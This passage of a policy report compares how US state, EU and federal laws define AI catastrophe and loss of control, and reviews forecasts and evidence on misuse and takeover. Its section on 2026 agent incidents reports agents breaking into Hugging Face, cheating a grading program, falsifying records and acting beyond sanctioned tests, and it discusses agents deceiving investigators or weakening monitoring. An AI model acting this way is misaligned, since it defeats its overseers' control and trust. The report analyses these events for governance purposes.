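The harm definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) now matches California's. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the strict causation wording is also gone. The compromise widened the definition by lowering the casualty threshold and adding evasion of control as a route to harm, but narrowed it by requiring a single incident and shortening the list of crimes. Lawmakers also dropped a separate ban on deploying any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

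The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and can spread at scale. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or their effects on such things as public health, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, and a company could interpret the definition to cover almost any harm or almost none.

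The code of practice is more specific. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies following the code must always assess these four and also look for others. The code describes loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which does not require anyone to be hurt.

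The code also comes closer than either state law to addressing recovery. It lists damage that is "difficult or impossible to reverse" among the features that help to identify a systemic risk. But it doesn't separate difficult from impossible, and a risk can be systemic without having this feature, so a signatory doesn't have to work out whether humanity could recover.

The U.S. Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now in the U.S. Code, separates the two framings, although it doesn't name AI. It defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Its examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies, a category broad enough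 to include AI. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) kept the two terms separate in the assessment they wrote under the Act at RAND, an American research organisation.

Congress could use such broad wording because the Act gives duties to officials, not companies. The U.S. Code requires these officials to report expert estimates of both kinds of risk over the next 30 years. They can estimate the chance of a setback to civilisation without having to prove in court that one has happened.

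| Law | Casualties | Money | Causes | Lost control that harms nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53 and amended RAISE** | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in a single incident | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Help with weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and certain crimes; evading control | Reportable only if the model deceives its developer and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
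| **RAISE as first passed** | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in damage | Weapons; unsupervised conduct that would be a crime | Reportable if it gives evidence of a higher risk of critical harm |
| **EU AI Act and code** | No number | No sum | Capabilities of the most advanced models; four named risks | Within the code's definition of loss of control |
| **2022 Act** | No number; extinction defines existential risk | No sum | Natural or man-made, including emerging technologies | Outside both definitions |

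### Loss of control in SB 53

SB 53 and the EU's code both address loss of control, but only the code treats losing the ability to shut a model down as a risk in itself. Under SB 53, a model that evades control poses a catastrophic risk only if its escape could foreseeably lead to more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in losses.

California's drafters chose a test that investigators can apply after an incident by counting deaths and serious injuries and adding up the cost of the damage. A judge can understand the result without a theory of machine autonomy. The test also excludes trivial failures. AI agents sometimes delete the wrong file or continue after a user has told them to stop, and a law that treated every such case as catastrophic would overwhelm officials with reports.

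The test is much less definite before an incident, when most of the duties apply. A developer has to judge whether more than 50 casualties are foreseeable and whether the risk is "material", but SB 53 doesn't say how probable the harm must be for the risk to count as material. It also does not define "evading the control", "loss of control" or "single incident".

The drafters gave up coverage of harm that is slow, spread out or bloodless. If an agent escaped its developer's control and stole $1 million from each of 2,000 companies over a year, the total would be $2 billion, but if a court treated each theft as a separate incident, none would come close to the limit. New York's first text had no single-incident requirement, so a court might have added the thefts together. People could also come to depend on AI over twenty years without any incident occurring, and an AI system could quietly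 gain lasting influence over a government without injuring anyone or damaging property.

SB 53's reporting rules also cover some incidents with far fewer than 50 casualties. Developers must report a loss of control that causes any death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that uses deception to subvert their controls or monitoring, even if nobody gets hurt, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. That duty therefore still depends on the prospect of large-scale harm, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in losses.

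The Hugging Face break-in would be a difficult case under this rule. Assuming it injured nobody, a duty to report it would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or merely found a channel that OpenAI wasn't watching. The agents were in a test, but SB 53 exempts only tests designed to elicit deception, so the exemption might not have applied. Lawyers would then have to argue whether the break-in made a much larger disaster materially more likely.

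An earlier draft of the bill was broader. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill became law, lists the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. They limited some categories of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm" and folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. The drafters therefore emphasized actual harm partly as a compromise with opponents, as well as to create a provable test.

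### Five hard cases

The differences between the laws are easier to see with particular events.

- **A faulty system.** A hospital system built on a frontier model miscalculates doses and seriously injures 60 patients in one day.
- **An epidemic.** Terrorists use expert-level help from a frontier model to start an epidemic that kills 500 million people.
- **A harmless escape.** An agent copies itself to outside servers, and engineers delete it a week later before it has hurt anyone or damaged anything.
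- **A bloodless takeover.** AI systems gain permanent control of the world's governments without killing anybody.
- **A gradual loss of influence.** Over several decades, people hand so many decisions to AI systems that they no longer have much say in how their societies develop.

The answers below are readings of the legal texts, and a court could well disagree with some of them.

| Case | SB 53 and amended RAISE | RAISE as first passed | EU AI Act and code | 2022 Act |
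|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty system hurts 60** | Probably not: enough casualties, but no listed route | No: fewer than 100 casualties | Probably not a systemic risk, but a serious incident | No |
| **Epidemic kills 500 million** | Yes | Yes, if the case passes the causation test | Yes | Global catastrophic, not existential |
| **Escaped agent harms nobody** | Only as evidence of a larger risk | Not a critical harm, but possibly a reportable incident | Yes, as loss of control | No |
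| **Bloodless, permanent takeover** | Only through property losses above $1 billion | Only through criminal losses of at least $1 billion | Yes | Probably global catastrophic, not existential |
| **Gradual loss of influence** | No | No | Arguable | Arguably global catastrophic, not existential |

The hospital case shows that SB 53 doesn't cover every accident, even with a low casualty threshold. The sixty casualties exceed the threshold of 50, but the system has not helped anyone make a weapon, and a dosing error is not an assault. A patient's lawyer could argue that the model had evaded its users' control, but that would stretch the words, since the model did the task the hospital wanted done, but did it badly. The list of causes therefore limits the law at least as much as the threshold does. The EU's AI Act has a much lower bar for a "serious incident", which can be a single death or serious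 harm to one person's health.

All the laws cover the epidemic, but they classify it differently. SB 53 puts it in the same category as an attack that injures 51 people. The 2022 Act places it below extinction, since about 94 per cent of humanity would survive. Its 500 million deaths would also fall short of the tenth of the world's population that Sundaram and Mani use as their marker for a global catastrophe, although few people would deny that so many deaths had set civilisation back.

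SB 53 excludes risks from information that was already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. If terrorists could have got the same instructions from a textbook, the exclusion might apply however many people died. That is reasonable in a law about AI, because the model would have added little, but it means the law could treat two equally deadly epidemics differently.

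The laws' framings differ most clearly in how they treat an escape that causes no harm. Under New York's first text, the escape of a model's weights (the internal numbers that training produces) or autonomous behaviour that no user had requested could be a "safety incident". The developer had to report either within 72 hours if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act kept the 72-hour deadline but adopted California's shorter list of incidents, so New York will probably receive fewer reports of harmless escapes.

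An official worried about AI takeover would badly want those reports, because reversible failures may be the only ones people get to learn from. An official worried about mass casualties has good reason to want them too, because the next escaped agent might end up in a hospital network.

A bloodless takeover by AI would be an existential catastrophe, but it isn't an existential risk under the 2022 Act because people would still exist. SB 53 might cover it by accident. AI systems seizing control would probably take money and computers along the way, and stealing more than $1 billion in a single incident would qualify. The law would then apply because of the theft, not because human self-government had ended, and it might not apply if people had handed over the assets willingly. The EU's code covers the takeover more directly, as a loss of control, and its examples of other risks include concentration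 of power and threats to democratic processes.

The gradual case involves no incident, crime or evasion, and none of the definitions covers it well. The AI Act's reference to society as a whole could include it, but the Act also ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and people might come to depend on cheap older ones. The code's definition concerns control over "a model", but in this scenario every model could have a working off switch that nobody dares to use. The 2022 Act's definition of global catastrophic risk also fits poorly, because it refers to "events or incidents".

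A better definition might not solve the problem, though. No single developer would have caused the change, so a duty on developers is an awkward remedy. Rules about which decisions a ministry or a bank may hand to an AI system would probably help more.

### Is 50 casualties too few?

Critics could say that SB 53 weakens the word "catastrophic" by applying it to harms as small as 51 serious injuries, which a bad coach crash can cause. Losing a tenth of the world's population would harm about 16 million times as many people. Critics could also worry that a developer might satisfy the law by studying small, fairly likely accidents while neglecting remote but enormous ones.

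The legislature's findings in SB 53 don't explain why it chose 50, but they do explain the law's purpose. According to the findings, prompt reports let the authorities monitor, assess and respond as dangerous capabilities emerge, and developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". On this view, the number marks where a developer has to start assessing and disclosing a risk, and isn't an estimate of how bad things could get. If the duties began at a million deaths, the state might learn nothing from smaller disasters with the same cause.

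SB 53's duties are also mild. It requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but does not prescribe a standard they must meet. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill from the same senator, Scott Wiener, and the Assembly committee called SB 53 "very light-touch". Applying such a mild duty at 51 casualties adds fairly little burden. New York's first text had a higher casualty threshold and also banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk. Two laws are too few to establish a pattern, but it would make sense for legislators to set a higher casualty threshold for a heavier duty.

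A low threshold also covers extinction, because an event that killed everyone would exceed the 50-person threshold. SB 53's definition needs no special clause to cover an engineered plague that nobody survives or a violent AI takeover. Officials worried about mass casualties and officials worried about extinction could therefore support the same legal text for sudden, violent harm.

An official worried about mass casualties and one worried about extinction might still disagree about what developers should do next. SB 53 mentions proportionality only in its findings, so a developer has no separate duty to do more about a risk of extinction than about a risk of 51 injuries. The official worried about extinction would want such a duty, perhaps one requiring stricter precautions against irreversible harms.

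Changing the casualty threshold would not cover a takeover without casualties. A legislature that wanted to cover one would need a separate trigger for loss of control, such as the EU code's definition or the list of incidents that New York dropped. In New York, the office that administers RAISE must publish an annual report from 2028, in which it can recommend changes to any part of the act. California's annual review of definitions, first due by 1 January 2027, covers only which models and developers count as "frontier", so the state's definition of harm will stay as it is unless legislators reopen it themselves.

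## Estimating likelihood and judging the evidence

Officials who divide money and staff between mass-casualty and existential risks need at least a rough idea of how likely each risk is, even though a legislature can define a catastrophe without one. Some of these risks have far better records than others.

Epidemics and cyberattacks happen regularly, so an analyst can count past cases, assess the damage, and ask how AI might make them more frequent or severe. An AI takeover has never happened, so there is no past rate to adjust. This is only weak evidence that a takeover is unlikely, because until recently no AI system could have attempted one. Extinction is even harder to judge from the past, because people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived.

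This contrast is limited, because analysts of AI-enabled bioterrorism also have to extrapolate. Nature has caused many deadly pandemics, but no terrorist group is known to have caused one. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* shows how analysts can extrapolate. If AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. That would add 12,000 expected deaths a year (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability). Dividing 12,000 by the extra 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, which is very close to the mass-casualty scenario at the start of this report.

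An analyst could also split a takeover into steps. AI systems would have to acquire goals that nobody intended, escape human control and defeat every attempt to stop them. But before 2026 there was little evidence about the first two steps outside experiments, and there is still no case of AI systems defeating every attempt to stop them.

### What forecasters expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent survey, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each risk they knew about, looking five years ahead. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths,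 more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage in areas such as democracy and civil rights.

The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5 per cent for "dangerous capabilities" and 21.0 per cent for "weapons and cyberattacks" if governments and companies took no new measures. The margins of error overlap almost completely. With practical, cost-effective precautions, both estimates fell to 12 per cent.

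The tied categories don't separate takeover from terrorism. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from malicious people, an AI system's own unintended goals or an accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a model that helps somebody make a pathogen could belong in both categories. Their separate category of AI misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals people didn't intend, is closer to loss of control. The experts put the chance of it causing a catastrophe at about 17 per cent, or 9 per cent with precautions.

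The survey also can't show how much of each figure comes from deaths. A cyberattack could cause $100 billion in losses without killing anyone and count the same as a plague or the permanent end of human self-government. Saeri and colleagues concede that a lasting authoritarian regime may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Their results are therefore useful for ranking broad kinds of severe harm, but not for estimating the risk of extinction.

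Forecasts about biology are narrower and easier to check. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent for 2028, or 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

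Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030. The institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do it in April 2025. By the experts' reasoning, the higher risk already applied before the study came out.

The experts were more hopeful about safeguards. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent. That estimate fell back to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to get round safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

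A laboratory trial later gave forecasters a reason to lower their estimates. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe it in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in making a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models. In the internet-only group, 6.6 per cent completed all three main tasks, compared with 5.2 per cent of the group that also had AI, a difference that could easily be chance. The median forecaster had expected 12 and 27 per cent respectively.

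After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They had also said that their estimate would rise to 0.7 per cent if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The completed trial used models from the summer of 2025, so it is weak evidence about what models can do at the end of 2026. But it shows that people can agree in advance on an experiment that would change their minds about AI and pathogens.

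### How far the groups disagree

Unlike the Delphi survey and the biology studies, an older tournament asked about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament, which brought experts and superforecasters together from June to October 2022. It asked them separately about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years and about extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

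The AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 per cent, while superforecasters put it at 2.13 per cent. The experts put the chance of extinction from AI at about 3 per cent, so they evidently thought an AI catastrophe would probably leave survivors.

Both groups also thought biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an analysis of the tournament. This makes sense if most epidemics are too small to kill a tenth of humanity, though an official might guess the opposite from the historical record. In the Delphi survey, where the threshold was a million deaths, weapons and cyberattacks ranked above misalignment. The categories don't match exactly, but the comparison suggests that the order of priorities depends heavily on the size of the disaster being considered.

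| Who estimated it | The event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, experts | Catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks (over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or equivalent) | 2025–2030 | 21% |
| Same | Catastrophe from AI misalignment | 2025–2030 | About 17% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, biology experts | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 2028 alone | 0.3%, or 1.5% with certain AI abilities |
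| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 tournament experts | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | 12% |
| Same tournament, superforecasters | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | 2.13% |

A risk of 1.5 per cent a year comes to about 7 per cent over five years. That is only a third of the Delphi figure for weapons and cyberattacks, even though an epidemic with 100,000 deaths is a much smaller event than one with a million. Some of the difference must come from cyberattacks, other weapons and financial losses. Some may also come from the choice of respondents. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, who may be unusually worried about it, and had them rate only the subjects they knew.

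In the tournament, the experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35 per cent, 35 times the superforecasters' estimate of 0.01 per cent. For a catastrophe by 2100, the experts' estimate was less than six times the superforecasters'. Participants argued for months, with rewards for persuading the other side, but the two groups' estimates didn't converge.

Their records haven't settled the dispute. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared their answers on 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Experts have done better on AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. That is a reason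 to trust the experts more about how soon powerful AI will arrive, but nobody has a record of predicting whether it would then kill people.

More recent estimates vary just as widely. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* repeated the question about AI killing more than a tenth of humanity with a new panel. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), also from the institute, gives the experts' answers as 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. It contrasts them with an estimate of 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which it describes as the chance of human extinction within a few decades. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the same company, has put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 per cent. People inside AI companies may know things that outsiders don't, but people who already fear AI may also be more likely to go into safety research.

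In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes Hubinger and asks why people don't "just make up a number". His scepticism is fair when a single figure comes with no definition or reasoning. But officials can't avoid the problem by refusing to give numbers, because if they spend nothing on a risk, they are already treating it as negligible.

The uncertainty extends beyond takeover. When Parry and colleagues first asked about a large human-caused outbreak, a quarter of the forecasters put the chance at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter at 1 per cent or more. Those two thresholds differ by a factor of 200, even though the subject has precedents, data and a laboratory trial under way.

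### The evidence for loss of control

In their October 2026 review, Uuk and colleagues assessed the quality of the experimental evidence rather than estimating a probability. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that an AI system might need to escape human control and seek power. Three reviewers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property, and had results that would apply outside the experiment.

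The reviewers concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible". Some evidence supports it, but the studies have serious limitations. They gave the same label to six of the eight properties, including strategic deception and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). The two studies of self-replication contradicted each other, so the reviewers called that evidence speculative. They judged situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested) to be weakly implausible. They gave no study a high rating for how well its results would carry over to the real world.

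"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the studies, so better experiments could strengthen the case even if the danger stayed the same. An official could easily misread the label as "unlikely". The review covered models only up to mid-2025 and excluded passive loss of control through delegation.

There is also reason to discount the evidence. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than dull ones. Half the team works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme AI risks. The verdict was cautious even though the studies were tilted towards alarming findings, which makes it more credible.

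The review advises governments to analyze loss of control separately from misuse, because loss of control begins with the AI system, misuse begins with a person, and they need different remedies. The Delphi survey's "dangerous capabilities" category combines the two. If better DNA screening reduced the risk of bioterrorism, the category's figure would fall, and a minister might conclude that AI systems had become easier to control.

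Uuk and colleagues also advise regulators not to take resources away from risks with stronger evidence, and not to demand the same standard of evidence for risks as different as these. An agency with a fixed budget can't fully follow both pieces of advice. Their partial answer is to study abilities that matter to both dangers, such as persuasion and self-replication. That helps with the easiest decisions but doesn't tell an agency how to divide the rest of its budget.

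### The agent incidents of 2026

All the studies in the review predate the break-in at Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of it. METR is an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

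Investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that marked their work. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the marking worked, whereas OpenAI's early account, relayed in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that they broke in to steal solutions.

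Several details are relevant to control. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. About 7 per cent of the agents whose records the investigators examined had falsified part of those records, though only in small tests and apparently to deceive the marking program rather than people.

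The investigation was limited to dates OpenAI chose and seven questions that METR and OpenAI agreed on. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR says that, apart from cases it flags, this removed nothing important to its conclusions. The team had to rely heavily on AI agents to read so much material, and METR says those agents were often unreliable. The investigation didn't examine whether the agents it investigated would have done something worse in other circumstances, which an official worried about takeover would most want to know.

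The Hugging Face case was one of several. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic also took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during AISI's own cyber tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). AISI called this "a shift in the risk landscape". METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

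The British government at first treated the summer's incidents mostly as failures of ordinary security. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a written statement to Parliament on 7 September, that existing best practice and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". He pointed out that they all arose in testing or development. Developers had sometimes deliberately reduced the safeguards, set up the test environments badly or told the models that they were in a simulation.

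Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, drew a very different conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), a personal essay, she wrote that compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Those agents could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its AI development. She wasn't sure people would get another warning as clear.

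Both accounts can be true. Poor security explains how the agents got out, while Cotra was more concerned with why they tried and how readily they cooperated. Better barriers would have stopped these agents without changing what they were inclined to do. The minister said the affected organisations had met the cyber-security standards in their jurisdictions, which is a further reason for caution. He also warned of a significant risk to public safety if AI's abilities outpaced the means of controlling them.

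In places, Cotra's essay claims more than the evidence supports. Nobody has a scale for rating an incident as half of a takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test, and willingness to cheat on one falls short of a plan to control a company. They also made little effort to hide from people. Cotra considers this lucky, because she thinks they could easily have hidden better if people had been the ones they were trying to fool.

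The two readings lead to different predictions. If bad security was the only problem, incidents should become rare as companies adopt good practice. If the models' inclinations also matter, agents should keep probing for ways out of well-defended systems, and more capable ones should sometimes succeed. The government has prepared for both. In his statement, Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build the capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. By 12 October, he was saying in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the government took the warnings of AI companies and their employees "extremely seriously".

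### The case for demonstrable risks

CAISSI's mandate directs it towards "demonstrable risks", with good reason. Such a rule stops an agency from chasing whichever story is most frightening and makes people who want new restrictions produce evidence. Without such evidence, expert opinion can be badly wrong. In the laboratory trial, the median virologist expected 40 per cent of novices with AI to complete the three tasks, nearly eight times the actual share.

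The rule suits misuse well, because people can usually learn from one case and prevent the next. Investigators can study a criminal's attack on a hospital, and health officials can use what they learned from the last pandemic to prepare for another. Waiting may allow terrible harm, but somebody is left to apply the lesson. A permanent loss of control would leave no chance to correct the mistake, so a government that insisted on seeing a complete demonstration first would act too late to prevent it.

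Even if officials also count evidence of the abilities and behaviour that a takeover would require, that evidence may arrive late. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers can't recreate the most dangerous situations, so their experiments may never be realistic enough to satisfy a sceptic. Publishing also takes time, and newer models had replaced the ones in the review before it was published. After a model is released, the worst incidents might be impossible to detect, trace to an AI system or recover from.

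An AI agent might deceive investigators by hiding what it can do or altering the records they rely on. Biologists don't have this problem with a virus, which doesn't behave differently because somebody is studying it. If agents became better at deception, the evidence could look more reassuring as the danger grew.

This way of arguing is dangerous because, if missing evidence never counted against a risk, anyone could demand money to prevent anything. The biology forecasters showed how to avoid this by stating beforehand how different trial results would change their estimates. Governments could ask the same of people who warn about takeover. For example, those people should lower their estimates if highly capable agents work under close observation for several years without trying to evade it. Sceptics should have to say what evidence would raise their estimates, and whether they could expect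 to see it while people could still act.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, also argues against waiting for better evidence. It finds that misuse and failures of critical systems already cause harm, while the conditions that could trigger existential risks remain poorly understood, which it treats as a reason to plan ahead. For harms that are hard to reverse, it calls for tests before release, limits set in advance and a way for people to shut the system down.

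Britain's National Risk Register, the official list of emergencies, had not gone that far early in the year. In February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face incident, the Cabinet Office was asked in Parliament whether the next edition would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the department that the register already referred to AI as a "chronic risk", a category for long-running pressures rather than sudden emergencies.

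### Which danger comes first

Officials might accept all this and still put misuse first because it seems closer. Experts in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.35 per cent by 2030 and 12 per cent by 2100, so they placed only about 3 per cent of the century's risk before 2030. A government with those expectations could reasonably work on pathogens and hackers for a few years before turning to AI takeover.

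Newer forecasts of AI progress make that timetable harder to defend. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. All the update's authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial, deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

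If they are right, AI with many of the abilities needed for a takeover could arrive before 2028, the year the Forecasting Research Institute chose for its questions about epidemics. Both dangers would then fall within the same planning period. Changing the timing alone can greatly alter the estimates. If a tenth of the tournament experts' 12 per cent fell before 2030, their estimate for that date would be 1.2 per cent, more than three times what they gave.

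The update is much weaker evidence that a takeover will happen. AI that surpasses human experts might remain under human control, and it could also make bioterrorists more dangerous, so its earlier arrival would bring both risks forward. The update relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company, and that estimate could be wrong. But Todd's comparison suggests that officials shouldn't dismiss short timelines just because they sound extreme, since most forecasters have recently underestimated progress.

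Governments also need time to act. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in 2025, but the law takes effect only at the start of 2027, the year the AI Futures Project expects AI to match the best researchers. If a legislature waited for a clearer demonstration than the Hugging Face case before starting work on loss of control, it might not finish in time.

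## Deciding how much prevention is worth

Officials who have settled on a probability for each danger still have to decide how much to spend on preventing it. Many governments use *cost-benefit analysis*, which compares a measure's cost with the monetary value of its benefits. When a measure saves lives, they have to put a monetary value on small changes in people's risk of death.

### The price of a small risk

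Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* where American agencies get that price. Researchers find out what people will pay to slightly lower their own chance of dying this year, often by 1 in 10,000. They can ask people directly, or look at what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra employers have to pay for dangerous jobs. If the average person would pay $1,300 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk, then 10,000 people would together pay $13 million for a measure that saves one of them on average. Economists call the $13 million the *value of a statistical life*.

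The US Department of Transportation's main estimate of the value of a statistical life was $11.8 million for 2021, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Prices and incomes have risen since then, so $13 million is a reasonable figure for today. It reflects how people trade money against small, private risks. It isn't a sum for which anyone would agree to die, and it may not apply to a danger that threatens everyone at once.

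Agencies also *discount* future benefits, counting them for less the later they arrive. The Environmental Protection Agency uses rates of 2 and 3 per cent a year, and the White House office that reviews regulations has told agencies to use 3 and 7 per cent. Saving a life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as saving one today at 3 per cent, and less than an eight-hundredth as much at 7 per cent.

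### An epidemic and a takeover compared

Suppose a country of 340 million people faces two dangers. Scenario A is an epidemic that would kill a million people, and scenario B is an AI takeover that would kill everyone. The government can fund a programme against either one at the same cost. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

| | Scenario A: epidemic | Scenario B: takeover |
|---|---|---|
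| **Deaths if it happens** | 1 million | 340 million |
| **Chance each year** | 1% | 0.01% |
| **Expected deaths each year** | 10,000 | 34,000 |
| **How much the programme cuts the chance** | By a tenth | By a hundredth |
| **Expected lives saved each year** | 1,000 | 340 |
| **Value at $13 million a life** | $13 billion | $4.4 billion |

The takeover is a hundred times less likely than the epidemic but would kill 340 times as many people, so it causes 3.4 times as many expected deaths. Expected deaths would be equal if the yearly chance of a takeover were about 0.003 per cent (10,000 divided by 340 million) instead of the 0.01 per cent in the table. Forecasters disagree about the chance of AI catastrophe by much more than a factor of three, so an official could easily reverse the order by choosing a different forecaster.

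Even with the probabilities fixed, the smaller danger can be the better one to spend money on. The epidemic programme saves nearly three times as many expected lives as the takeover programme because it removes a much larger share of the risk it targets. If each programme cost $5 billion a year, only the epidemic programme would be worth its cost. The takeover programme would have to cut the chance of a takeover by about 3 per cent, instead of 1 per cent, to save as many expected lives.

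Officials can probably do more about epidemics than about AI, since they have long experience with vaccines and disease surveillance, whereas safety techniques for much more capable AI remain unproven. But work on AI safety could still turn out to achieve more, because the first few researchers in a neglected field may find easy improvements of the kind that a well-funded field made long ago.

The table also counts only the country's own citizens. A takeover would kill about eight billion people worldwide, so a government that valued foreigners' lives equally would credit the takeover programme with saving about 8,000 expected lives. But an epidemic would also cross borders. If it killed the same share of people everywhere, the expected lives saved by both programmes would rise by the same factor, and the epidemic programme would still save more.

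### Adding future generations

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from being born. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that this makes extinction far worse than even the largest disaster that people survive. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), quotes the passage, in which Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people, Parfit thought, see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. He thought the difference between 99 and 100 per cent was "very much greater". His argument needs four premises:

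1. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old.
2. If 1 per cent of people survived, their descendants would eventually rebuild, so most of humanity's possible future would still happen.
3. If nobody survived, none of it would.
4. The loss of those future lives matters in the same way as the loss of present ones.

Many people don't share Parfit's view until they are asked to think about the future. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent among people prompted to think about long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent among those asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

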